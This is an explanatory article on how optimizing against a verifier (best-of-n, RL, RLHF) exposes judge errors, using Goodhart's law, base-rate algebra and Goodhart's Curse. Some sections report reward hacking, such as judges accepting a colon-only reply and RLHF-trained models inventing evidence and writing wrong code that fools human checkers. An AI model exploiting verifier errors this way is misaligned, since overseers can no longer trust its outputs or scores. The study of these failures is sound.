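# Why a verifier's measured accuracy overstates its accuracy on optimized outputs

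## What a verifier is and how outputs are optimized against one

A verifier is anything that scores an AI model's outputs or sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable. It can be a program, a suite of tests, another model or a person. Developers use verifiers to measure how good a model is and to improve models, either by keeping the outputs that score well or by training a model to produce more of them. Tests of a verifier's accuracy usually cover only its use for measurement.

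Suppose a company wants a model that answers medical questions. Doctors' time is expensive, so the company has a second AI model, the judge, mark each answer right or wrong. The judge's marks match doctors' marks on 950 of 1,000 answers. The company then trains the answering model, rewarding every answer the judge marks right, and the share of answers marked right climbs from 59% to 94%. The 95% agreement was measured on answers from before training, so it doesn't show how many of the new answers are correct. Nearly all of them are if the judge errs at the same rates as on the old answers, but very few may be if training has led the model towards the kind of wrong answer that the judge marks right.

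Agreement of about this size is common. Human reviewers in *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on healthcare paperwork, agreed with the AI judge in 112 of 120 comparisons (93.3%), the same rate at which they agreed with one another. The judge in *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared three AI judges with the pooled labels of five experts and found exact agreement of 89% and 92% on two of the scores, and 66.7% on the third, which had five levels. In all three cases, the judges scored answers from models doing the benchmark's tasks. These are *ordinary outputs*, meaning they were sampled from a model without selecting or training for a high score from the judge. *Optimized outputs* are selected for a high score or come from a model trained to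 score highly.

### Kinds of verifier and kinds of error

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, sorts automatic verifiers by what they compare an output with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer by fixed rules. An execution-based checker runs the output, for example a program against a set of tests, or a mathematical proof through a proof-checking program such as Lean. A model-based verifier is a language model that reads the output and gives a verdict. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes another kind that is important in the history of the subject, the reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and returns a single number for how good an answer is. The word *judge* covers any verifier that is a model or a person, as opposed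 to an exact check.

Exact checks make mistakes too. A checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of mathematics checkers, tested several configurations on the same correct answers, rewritten in equivalent forms. The share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% across configurations. Gupta and Joshi describe the opposite mistake, in a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. Even Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, and that statement may not match the problem someone meant to pose.

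The *proxy score* is what a verifier reports, and *true quality* is what its designer wanted it to measure. True quality determines what counts as an error. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning and not just right answers, accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is an error.

For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, four counts hold all the information. Here is one way the medical judge could have reached its 950 agreements:

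| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 590 | 410 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from the table, and they have different denominators:

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (570 + 380) / 1,000, or 95%.
- The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts: 20 / 400, or 5%.
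- The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects: 30 / 600, also 5%.
- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct: 570 / 590, or 96.6%.

Judges with the same accuracy can make quite different kinds of mistakes. A judge that made all 50 of its mistakes by rejecting correct answers would have perfect precision and a false positive rate of zero, while one that made all 50 by accepting wrong answers would have a precision of 92.3% and a false positive rate of 12.5%. Real verifiers also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report a rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, and a language-model verifier with 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

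A reward model returns a number rather than a verdict, so it does not fit the table directly. Its accuracy usually means the share of answer pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Its error on a single answer is the gap between the proxy score and true quality.

### Selecting the best of n

The simplest way to optimize against a score is best-of-n sampling. The developer samples n outputs from the model for the same prompt, the verifier scores each one, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The model does not change. Lambert notes that chat products apply related techniques in their most expensive tiers, where they use extra computation on each query.

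Selection becomes stronger as the number of sampled outputs, n, increases. The highest-ranked output falls outside the verifier's top 1% of the model's ordinary outputs only if all n samples do, which happens with probability 0.99 to the power n. It therefore comes from the top 1% about one time in ten when n = 10 and nearly always when n = 1,000.

Because the method is simple, it also serves as a test of the verifier. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used several scores to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries. One was ROUGE, an older measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, and three were reward models. People rated the summaries ROUGE selected lower than those the reward models selected, and the quality of ROUGE's selections began to decline much sooner as the number of candidates grew.

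### Training against a score

Reinforcement learning changes the model. Researchers call the model under training the *policy*; a model that only supplies outputs for scoring is a *generator*. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm behind many recent reasoning models, one round of training goes as follows. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the verifier gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

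A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

(In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Updating the policy's parameters makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The updated policy then generates new answers for the next round. Training can go over the same questions hundreds or thousands of times.

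Take a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If one of the two accepted answers is in fact wrong, its advantage is still +1.73, exactly the same as that of the correct one. Gupta and Joshi draw the general conclusion that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, false positives included. (If the judge accepts all eight, or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.)

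An *exploitable error* is a false positive whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. An isolated false positive does little harm. But some AI judges, for example, approve a response that consists only of a colon. A policy that happens to produce one receives a reward and becomes slightly more likely to produce another, so it receives more rewards in the next round.

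Best-of-n can only return one of the n outputs that the original model wrote. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model that the previous step produced, so a long run can arrive at outputs that the original model would practically never have written.

### Measuring how far the outputs have moved

To compare amounts of optimization, researchers measure how far the new distribution of outputs lies from the old one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the original model produces output y, and π(y) for the probability after optimization. Then

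KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)] over outputs y drawn from π

The KL divergence is the average, over the optimized outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An explanatory post by OpenAI illustrates this with a procedure that draws outputs from the original model until one falls in a chosen set. The KL divergence of that procedure is minus the logarithm of the set's original probability. One nat corresponds to a set that holds 37% of the original probability, and ten nats to a set that holds about 1 part in 22,000.

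For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If an output scores higher than a share u of ordinary outputs, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all score below it. The KL divergence of best-of-n from ordinary sampling is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. Because the divergence grows only logarithmically with n, optimizing hard with best-of-n takes an impractical number of samples.

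The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though papers had treated it as exact for years. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large n becomes, selection can at most return the good output every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true divergence when the model rarely produces the same output twice among its n samples, which is a reasonable assumption for long free-text answers but much less so for one-word ones.

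According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the starting policy before true quality started to decline. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per question to reach the same divergence. *Overoptimization* is the stage when the proxy score still rises while true quality falls. To delay it, developers often reduce the reward in proportion to the KL divergence, and this penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models have dropped the penalty, partly because the rewards in mathematics and code seemed less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

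KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization across methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n does for the same improvement. Some of a policy's drift is unrelated to the score, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while adding few nats of divergence.

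### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The general worry is much older than language models. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past statistics is liable to collapse when people start using it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Neither version explains why this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, building on a classification Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2017.

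Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a score equals true quality plus random error, choosing the highest score favors both high quality and errors that raise the score. If a teacher's marks vary randomly by a few points from day to day, the essay with the highest mark out of a hundred will probably be good, but not quite as good as its mark. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

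Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization produces outputs outside the range where anyone checked the link between score and quality. Suppose that longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data. The model may then score longer answers higher without limit. If it does, optimizing against it will produce rambling answers far longer than any in that data, at lengths where adding more no longer improves an answer.

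In causal Goodhart, someone changes a measure without changing what it is supposed to track, as when a teacher raises students' grades by altering the grade book. Gao and colleagues expected this to behave much like regressional Goodhart when a policy optimizes against a reward model, because part of the optimization goes into features that correlate with quality but don't contribute to it. That leaves three mechanisms to distinguish for verifier accuracy.

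Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with aims of its own. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, the British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. In AI, the second agent is a policy that actively manipulates its verifier. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models strong enough to do it.

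Researchers disagree about how far developers can rely on a judge's 95% accuracy under these pressures. Some think ordinary accuracy is almost no guide to what happens under strong optimization, because a powerful enough search will find the judge's mistakes however rare they are. Others, relying largely on the measurements of Gao and colleagues, think accuracy falls gradually and predictably. They expect *graceful degradation*, a slow loss of true quality without collapse, which would let developers stop in time. Gupta and Joshi argue that the kind of error matters more than the rate, since a policy can learn to exploit some mistakes and not others.

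## An error rate belongs to a verifier and a set of outputs together

Supporters of all three views agree that the medical judge's 95% score describes the judge together with the 1,000 answers the doctors marked. The same judge could score differently on another 1,000 answers without any change in how it grades any single answer.

A false positive rate is an average over wrong outputs. Write a(y) for the probability that the verifier accepts output y, and D(y) for the share of all wrong outputs that are y. Then

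false positive rate = the sum of D(y) × a(y) over all wrong outputs y

The verifier determines a(y). The model that wrote the outputs, and any selection among them, determine D(y). The false negative rate is the same kind of average, but over correct outputs and with rejection in place of acceptance.

The medical judge accepted 20 of 400 wrong answers. Suppose 20 of the 400 wrong answers cited a clinical trial that does not exist, and the judge accepted 12 of those (60%) and 8 of the other 380 (2.1%). The false positive rate is 5% × 60% + 95% × 2.1%, or 5%. Now suppose that after training, 80% of the model's wrong answers cite an invented trial. The rate becomes 80% × 60% + 20% × 2.1%, or 48%, although the judge still accepts 60% of the wrong answers that cite an invented trial and 2.1% of the others.

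The proportion of correct outputs can change between testing a verifier and using it, and so can the kinds of wrong outputs. A developer can correct for a new proportion with simple algebra, but new kinds of wrong outputs change the false positive rate itself, so the developer has to measure that rate again.

### When the proportion of correct answers changes

Suppose that a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, whatever the answers look like. Let θ be the share of answers that are correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the share the judge accepts:

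share accepted = θ × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − θ) × false positive rate

The first term counts correct answers and the second counts wrong ones, so precision is the first term divided by the sum of both. For 10,000 answers, this gives:

| Share of answers that are correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,550 | 50 | 99.4% | 95% |
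| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95.0% | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 67.9% | 95% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16.1% | 95% |

Accuracy is 95% in every row, while precision falls from nearly perfect to about one in six. The bottom row is realistic for hard problems. If a model solves a mathematics problem once in a hundred attempts, a developer who samples many solutions and keeps those the judge accepts will keep about five wrong ones for every correct one. Successful training makes correct solutions more common, which moves the model up the table and raises precision as long as the two error rates stay the same.

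If they do hold, the developer can work backwards from the share accepted to the share correct:

θ = (share accepted − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges because the raw share of outputs a judge accepts can be far from the model's true accuracy. A judge that accepts everything gives every model a score of 100%. A judge with a 30% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate would give a score of 42% to a model that is right 20% of the time and 87% to one that is right 95% of the time, so its scores are too high for weak models and too low for strong ones.

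For the medical company, the formula turns the 59% of answers accepted before training into 60% correct, which matches the doctors' count. It turns the 94% accepted after training into 98.9% correct. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that using the correction on a new set of answers requires the judge's verdicts to depend only on whether an answer is correct. In the notation above, a(y) must be the same for every wrong answer, and likewise for every correct one. A judge that accepts 60% of answers with invented trials and 2.1% of other wrong answers does not meet this condition.

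Suppose the verifier accepts 94% of answers after training and its false negative rate is still 5%. If training has raised the false positive rate to 93%, half of the answers are correct. If it has raised the rate to 94%, none of them are. The estimate is this sensitive to the new false positive rate, which nobody has measured, because the denominator of the formula is now close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of that denominator.

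### When the wrong answers become harder to spot

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a verifier's error rate depends on which model wrote the wrong answers. They used 15 language models, each as both generator and verifier. The generators wrote 64 solutions to every problem in a collection that included 2,347 mathematics problems from eight benchmarks. The verifiers read a sample of these solutions without seeing the correct answer, reasoned in writing and gave a verdict. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could tell which verdicts were right.

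Strong models fail mostly on hard problems, while weak ones also fail on easy ones, so a simple comparison of their wrong solutions would confuse the effect of the generator with that of problem difficulty. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared verifiers' false positive rates, the share of wrong solutions they accept, only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. On these problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the other verifiers showed the same pattern, in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning.

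Acceptance rates for correct solutions varied much less. Most verifiers accepted more than 70% of correct solutions from any generator, and somewhat more from strong generators than from weak ones. If half of the solutions were correct and the verifier accepted 95% of those, the two false positive rates would give it a precision of 75% on the weak model's solutions and 53% on the strong model's, where accepting every solution would give 50%.

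Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how strong models go wrong. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips. A strong model that overlooks a case early carries the mistake through consistently, and the finished solution reads well. To check this, they had a separate AI judge look for surface-level errors, and it found fewer in solutions from stronger generators.

Nobody in this experiment selected solutions for high verifier scores or trained a model to produce them. Qwen3-32B was simply better at the problems than Llama-3.1-8B. So a verifier may lose much of its ability to catch mistakes when a developer replaces the model that writes the solutions with a better one, even before any optimization begins.

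False negatives also vary, but mainly with the difficulty of the problem. Gupta and Joshi, citing this study, report that the verifier rejected 49.0% of correct solutions for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest. Verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems their own answer is often wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

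### How often selection finds a rare error

Selection changes the wrong outputs in a way that simple probability can describe. Take a set of wrong outputs that a verifier scores too high, and let e be its ordinary probability, meaning the chance that a single sample from the model falls in the set. All n samples miss the set with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so at least one hits it with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most ne

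Best-of-n can return an output from the set only if one of the samples is in it. The formula is therefore a ceiling on how often this error gets through. For an error that turns up once in 1,000 ordinary outputs, the ceiling is 1.0% at n = 10, 9.5% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000. (The simpler bound ne gives 1%, 10% and 100%, so it is accurate only while it is small.)

Selection reaches the ceiling only if the wrong outputs in the set score higher than everything else the model writes. The exact formula for best-of-n from Beirami and colleagues shows how much this matters. If a share t of ordinary outputs scores higher than the set and the rest score lower, the selected output comes from the set with probability

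(1 − t)ⁿ − (1 − t − e)ⁿ

When t is zero, this is the ceiling. When t is 1%, the same once-in-1,000 error gets through 0.9% of the time at n = 10, almost as often as if it had the top score. At n = 1,000 it gets through about once in 36,000 selections, because at least one of the thousand samples nearly always scores higher. Selecting from a few samples therefore makes any fairly high-scoring error more common, by a factor of n at most. With many samples, the only errors returned are those that outscore almost every correct answer, but they may be returned most of the time.

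A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives all accepted outputs the same score. If the developer breaks the tie at random, the chance of keeping a wrong answer is one minus the verifier's precision on that question, however large n is. If the model answers correctly 60% of the time, the once-in-1,000 error is the verifier's only mistake, and n is 1,000, that chance is about 0.17% rather than 63%. If the model answers correctly only 1% of the time, and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, the chance is 84%.

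The 63% figure also depends on the error being equally likely on every question. If the error makes up 10% of the outputs on one question in a hundred and never occurs on the others, its average probability under ordinary sampling is still 0.001. Best-of-1,000 would then return it almost every time on that one question, for an overall rate of 1%. Among equally frequent errors, those that can occur on any question are therefore the most dangerous under heavy selection.

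Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of n to limit how much more likely an output becomes, because repeated updates can keep multiplying its probability. If a kind of output makes up one in 1,000 of a model's outputs, training the model to produce only that kind takes a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. That is less than the 10 or so nats that OpenAI reported for reinforcement learning before quality started to fall. A policy that has moved this far could in principle produce only the rare error. Whether it does depends on what training rewards and which outputs the policy samples.

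### What a clean test can certify

Suppose a developer tests a verifier on N random outputs and finds no errors. If errors make up a share e of ordinary outputs, the test misses all of them with probability (1 − e)ᴺ. The usual convention is to rule out any value of e that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − e)ᴺ equal to 0.05 gives

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is about 3/N

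If N samples contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate e is below about 3/N. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After a thousand samples without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

Only the test's wrong outputs count toward the false positive rate. If the medical judge had accepted none of the 400 wrong answers, its false positive rate could still have been as high as 0.75%.

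The same calculation applies to testing and selection. An error that occurs in 0.3% of ordinary samples has a 5% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 samples. If it is equally likely on every question, it has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among the 1,000 samples that best-of-1,000 draws for a single question. To keep the bound ne down to 1% at n = 1,000, a developer needs e to be at most one in 100,000, and certifying that takes about 300,000 reliably labeled samples with no errors. At n = 10, 3,000 samples are enough. The number of test samples needed grows in proportion to n, and few published tests of judges come near even 3,000.

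The 3/N rule applies only to random samples from the model the developer will optimize. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a test that generates cases meant to expose bugs in a verifier and compares the verifier's verdicts with those of a stricter one. This can uncover errors that random sampling would take very long to find. But the paper cautions that a false positive rate of zero in such a test applies only to the generated cases. The 3/N rule does not apply here because the cases are not random samples from a policy.

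Rare failures also appear without any selection, simply because people use a model a great deal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If the queries produce a bad output with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad output is

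1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

When all the probabilities are equal, this is the formula for best-of-n again.

Jones and colleagues found a way to forecast failures somewhat rarer than 3/N. They estimated the probability of a bad output for each test query, which can be tiny but above zero even when no bad output appears. The highest of these probabilities rose along a predictable curve as the number of queries increased, so they could extend the curve to larger numbers. In tests of whether models would give instructions for making dangerous substances, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

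That is useful for planning a release, but the method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Optimizing against a verifier changes the distribution of outputs, so the same assumption about outputs fails. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several other methods for estimating rare behaviour, along with automated red teaming, which searches for inputs that make a model fail. Such a search can prove that a failure exists, but it does not measure how often the failure would occur in ordinary use.

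### Error rates before and after training

Learning how optimization changes an error rate requires measuring the rate on outputs from a trained policy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) does this with human judges, comparing models before and after RLHF on two tasks. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward that imitates human judgments.

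One task was reading comprehension, with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a dataset called QuALITY. The model chose between two answers to a question about the passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained two versions of it. The reward model for one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the reward model for the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The other task was programming, with problems from a dataset called APPS that have 34 tests each on average. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests, but the training reward required it to pass only the two easiest. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in much the same way, with two or three simple tests.

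Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the chance to run it. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts. For a fair comparison, the false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

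| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly improved. After training, the reading models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so their mistakes did not come from less effort. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the remaining wrong answers misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible.

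The policy was optimized only indirectly against the people whose error rates rose, because they scored no outputs during training. It learned to exploit an automatic proxy for human judgment, and the same strategies also misled those people.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The program cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model never saw the story. A model that lacks the information to answer correctly can only learn to sound right. The three researchers repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, using the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the proxy score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human study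 or retrain with the other reading reward, and they looked only briefly at the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that many companies have to shorten long texts in training, and they defend hiding the passage from the reward model because real people often have no time to check a long source. The critique makes it doubtful that well-run training would have the same effect, but it doesn't change the error rates in the table. People from the same pool, with the same time limit and on the same questions, accepted many more wrong answers from one model than from the other.

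In some kinds of training, the verifier changes along with the policy. Majority-vote training, for example, uses no known correct answers. The policy answers each problem several times, and each answer that matches the most common one receives a reward. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. They tracked reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match what a check against the true answer would have given.

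Reward accuracy can be high even when the vote is wrong. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, two of them are "12", and the other six all differ from one another. The vote rewards the two 12s and gives the other six nothing, so 75% of the rewards are accurate. But training makes "12" more likely. Once all eight answers are "12", every reward is wrong, and the false positive rate on this problem has risen from 25% to 100%.

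Something like this happened across the whole training set. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within some 260 steps while the proxy score kept rising. He et al. report that the model at first matched or beat one trained on true answers on three competition benchmarks, then declined. Careful tuning delayed the collapse until about step 1,000 but did not prevent it. These figures come from real optimization, but they do not isolate its effect on a fixed verifier, because both D(y) and a(y) changed as the policy's votes changed.

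Training remained stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently collapsed with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to changes in the model that push all its answers the same way, for example towards a favourite number. Such a change gains from the vote on every problem, while a change that affects only one problem gains only from that problem, so the pull of the shared change grows with the number of problems. Removing the shared component prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. A stable trial run on a hundred problems may therefore be a poor guide to the full run.

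Training against a fixed verifier does not always raise the verifier's error rate. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models to write code against the tests in MBPP, a set of Python exercises. These tests let some wrong programs pass, so a comparison group trained against stricter ones. After 400 steps, the comparison group scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems. The MBPP tests kept rewarding some wrong programs, but the amount of wrong code they rewarded stayed flat throughout training.

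Other fixed verifiers have done much worse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports training that drove false positive rates close to 100% when the verifier had certain errors built in. Gupta and Joshi describe a weak judge of medical answers whose mistakes became more common as training went on. Such measurements are still rare, since almost all the error rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey come from fixed sets of outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

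## The view that ordinary accuracy says little about strong optimization

The most pessimistic of the three views rests on the fact that accuracy is an average, so rare outputs barely affect it. If one output in 10,000 fools the medical judge completely, its accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. But a strong optimizer looks for the highest-scoring outputs, which may be the rare ones the judge badly overrates. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that a reward model should be assessed by the true quality of the policy optimized against it, because prediction error on the original outputs is not enough.

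Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known argument for this view. He calls it Goodhart's Curse because it combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis.

### From the optimizer's curse to Goodhart's Curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. They showed that such people should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. The cause is the one behind regressional Goodhart: choosing the highest estimate also selects for upward errors. (Auction theorists know a related effect as the winner's curse: the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.)

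If the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the average disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.54 with ten and 3.24 with a thousand.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that also covers options of unequal value. Call the chosen option c and the truly best option b. Then

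estimate(c) − value(c) ≥ estimate(c) − value(b) ≥ estimate(b) − value(b)

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the right-hand one because no option has a higher estimate than c. The last expression is the error in the estimate of one fixed option, and that error averages zero. So the average disappointment cannot be negative.

Yudkowsky applies this to an AI that maximizes a proxy for what people want. Even if the proxy is right on average, the AI will tend to choose outcomes whose proxy scores are too high. This requires no hostile intent, because high scores are easiest to find among those outcomes. A more powerful AI searches more options and so finds larger errors.

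His example has ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 100. The highest estimate among the good actions is typically about 12.3. Each bad action has about a 37% chance of beating that, so all five fall short only about 10% of the time (0.63⁵). An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate therefore picks a bad one about nine times in ten. The estimate for that bad action averages a little over 100, but its true value is −20. The agent's choices are worth about −17 on average, while picking an action at random would be worth −5.

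These estimates would do poorly on an ordinary test too, because they rank a good action above a bad one only 62% of the time. But suppose only one action in 1,000 is of the bad, noisy kind. A test on 500 random actions would probably include none of these. An agent would take a bad action about 0.4% of the time when choosing among 10 random actions, 30% among 1,000, and 97% among 10,000.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler proposed pulling every estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulling noisier estimates harder. In Yudkowsky's example, the true values have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15. An agent that knows this and how noisy each estimate is would lower an estimate of 108 for a noisy action to about −2.5, but would lower an estimate of 12.3 for a precise action only to 12.0. It would therefore choose a good action almost every time.

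Yudkowsky replies that the agent's beliefs about noise can also contain mistakes, and a wide search will find those. If the agent wrongly treats just one of the five noisy estimates as precise, it chooses that estimate's action about 37% of the time. He makes the same objection to an AI that avoids outcomes whose value it is unsure about, because its search would favour outcomes it is confidently wrong about.

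### Theorems about optimizing a flawed score

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) formalizes part of this argument by showing that a learned reward with low error on its training distribution does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the true quality lost by using the policy that the learned reward favors instead of the best available policy.

Suppose, for example, that true quality runs from 0 to 1, and a reward model scores every output correctly except for one group of worthless outputs, which it scores at 1.1. If ordinary sampling produces outputs from this group with probability e, the average error is 1.1e, which can be arbitrarily small. A policy that fully maximizes the reward still produces only worthless outputs, so its regret is 1 however small e is.

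A small enough average error would rule out large errors on individual outputs. If every output has a probability of at least p under ordinary sampling, and the average error is ε, then no output can have an error above ε/p. This bound is useful only if ε is smaller than p, and for text p is tiny. Even if each token in a 100-token answer had a probability of one half, the whole answer would have a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, and no test could establish an average error that low.

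This argument needs a policy that maximizes the reward completely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a related result for best-of-n, which is a much weaker optimizer. They measure a reward model by its mean squared error on ordinary outputs, ε². Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they show that for any n there are cases in which best-of-n falls short of a good reference policy by at least

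√(n × ε²) = ε√n

A verifier's average error can be small even if its errors on rare outputs are large. Outputs with a combined probability of 1/n can each have a squared error of nε² while adding only ε² to the mean squared error. Best-of-n sampling draws at least one such output about 63% of the time. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the errors on these outputs can be as large as 0.5 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 400. Huang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss, with a term that grows at the same rate as these errors, so knowing ε does give some assurance when n is small.

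For reinforcement learning, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a similar limit, which combines the reward model's error on its training data with a factor for how far the policy's outputs have moved from that data. A low error on the training data therefore guarantees less as the policy drifts further.

Omitted features are another source of error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value, and a robot whose proxy counts only some of them. People always prefer more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another.

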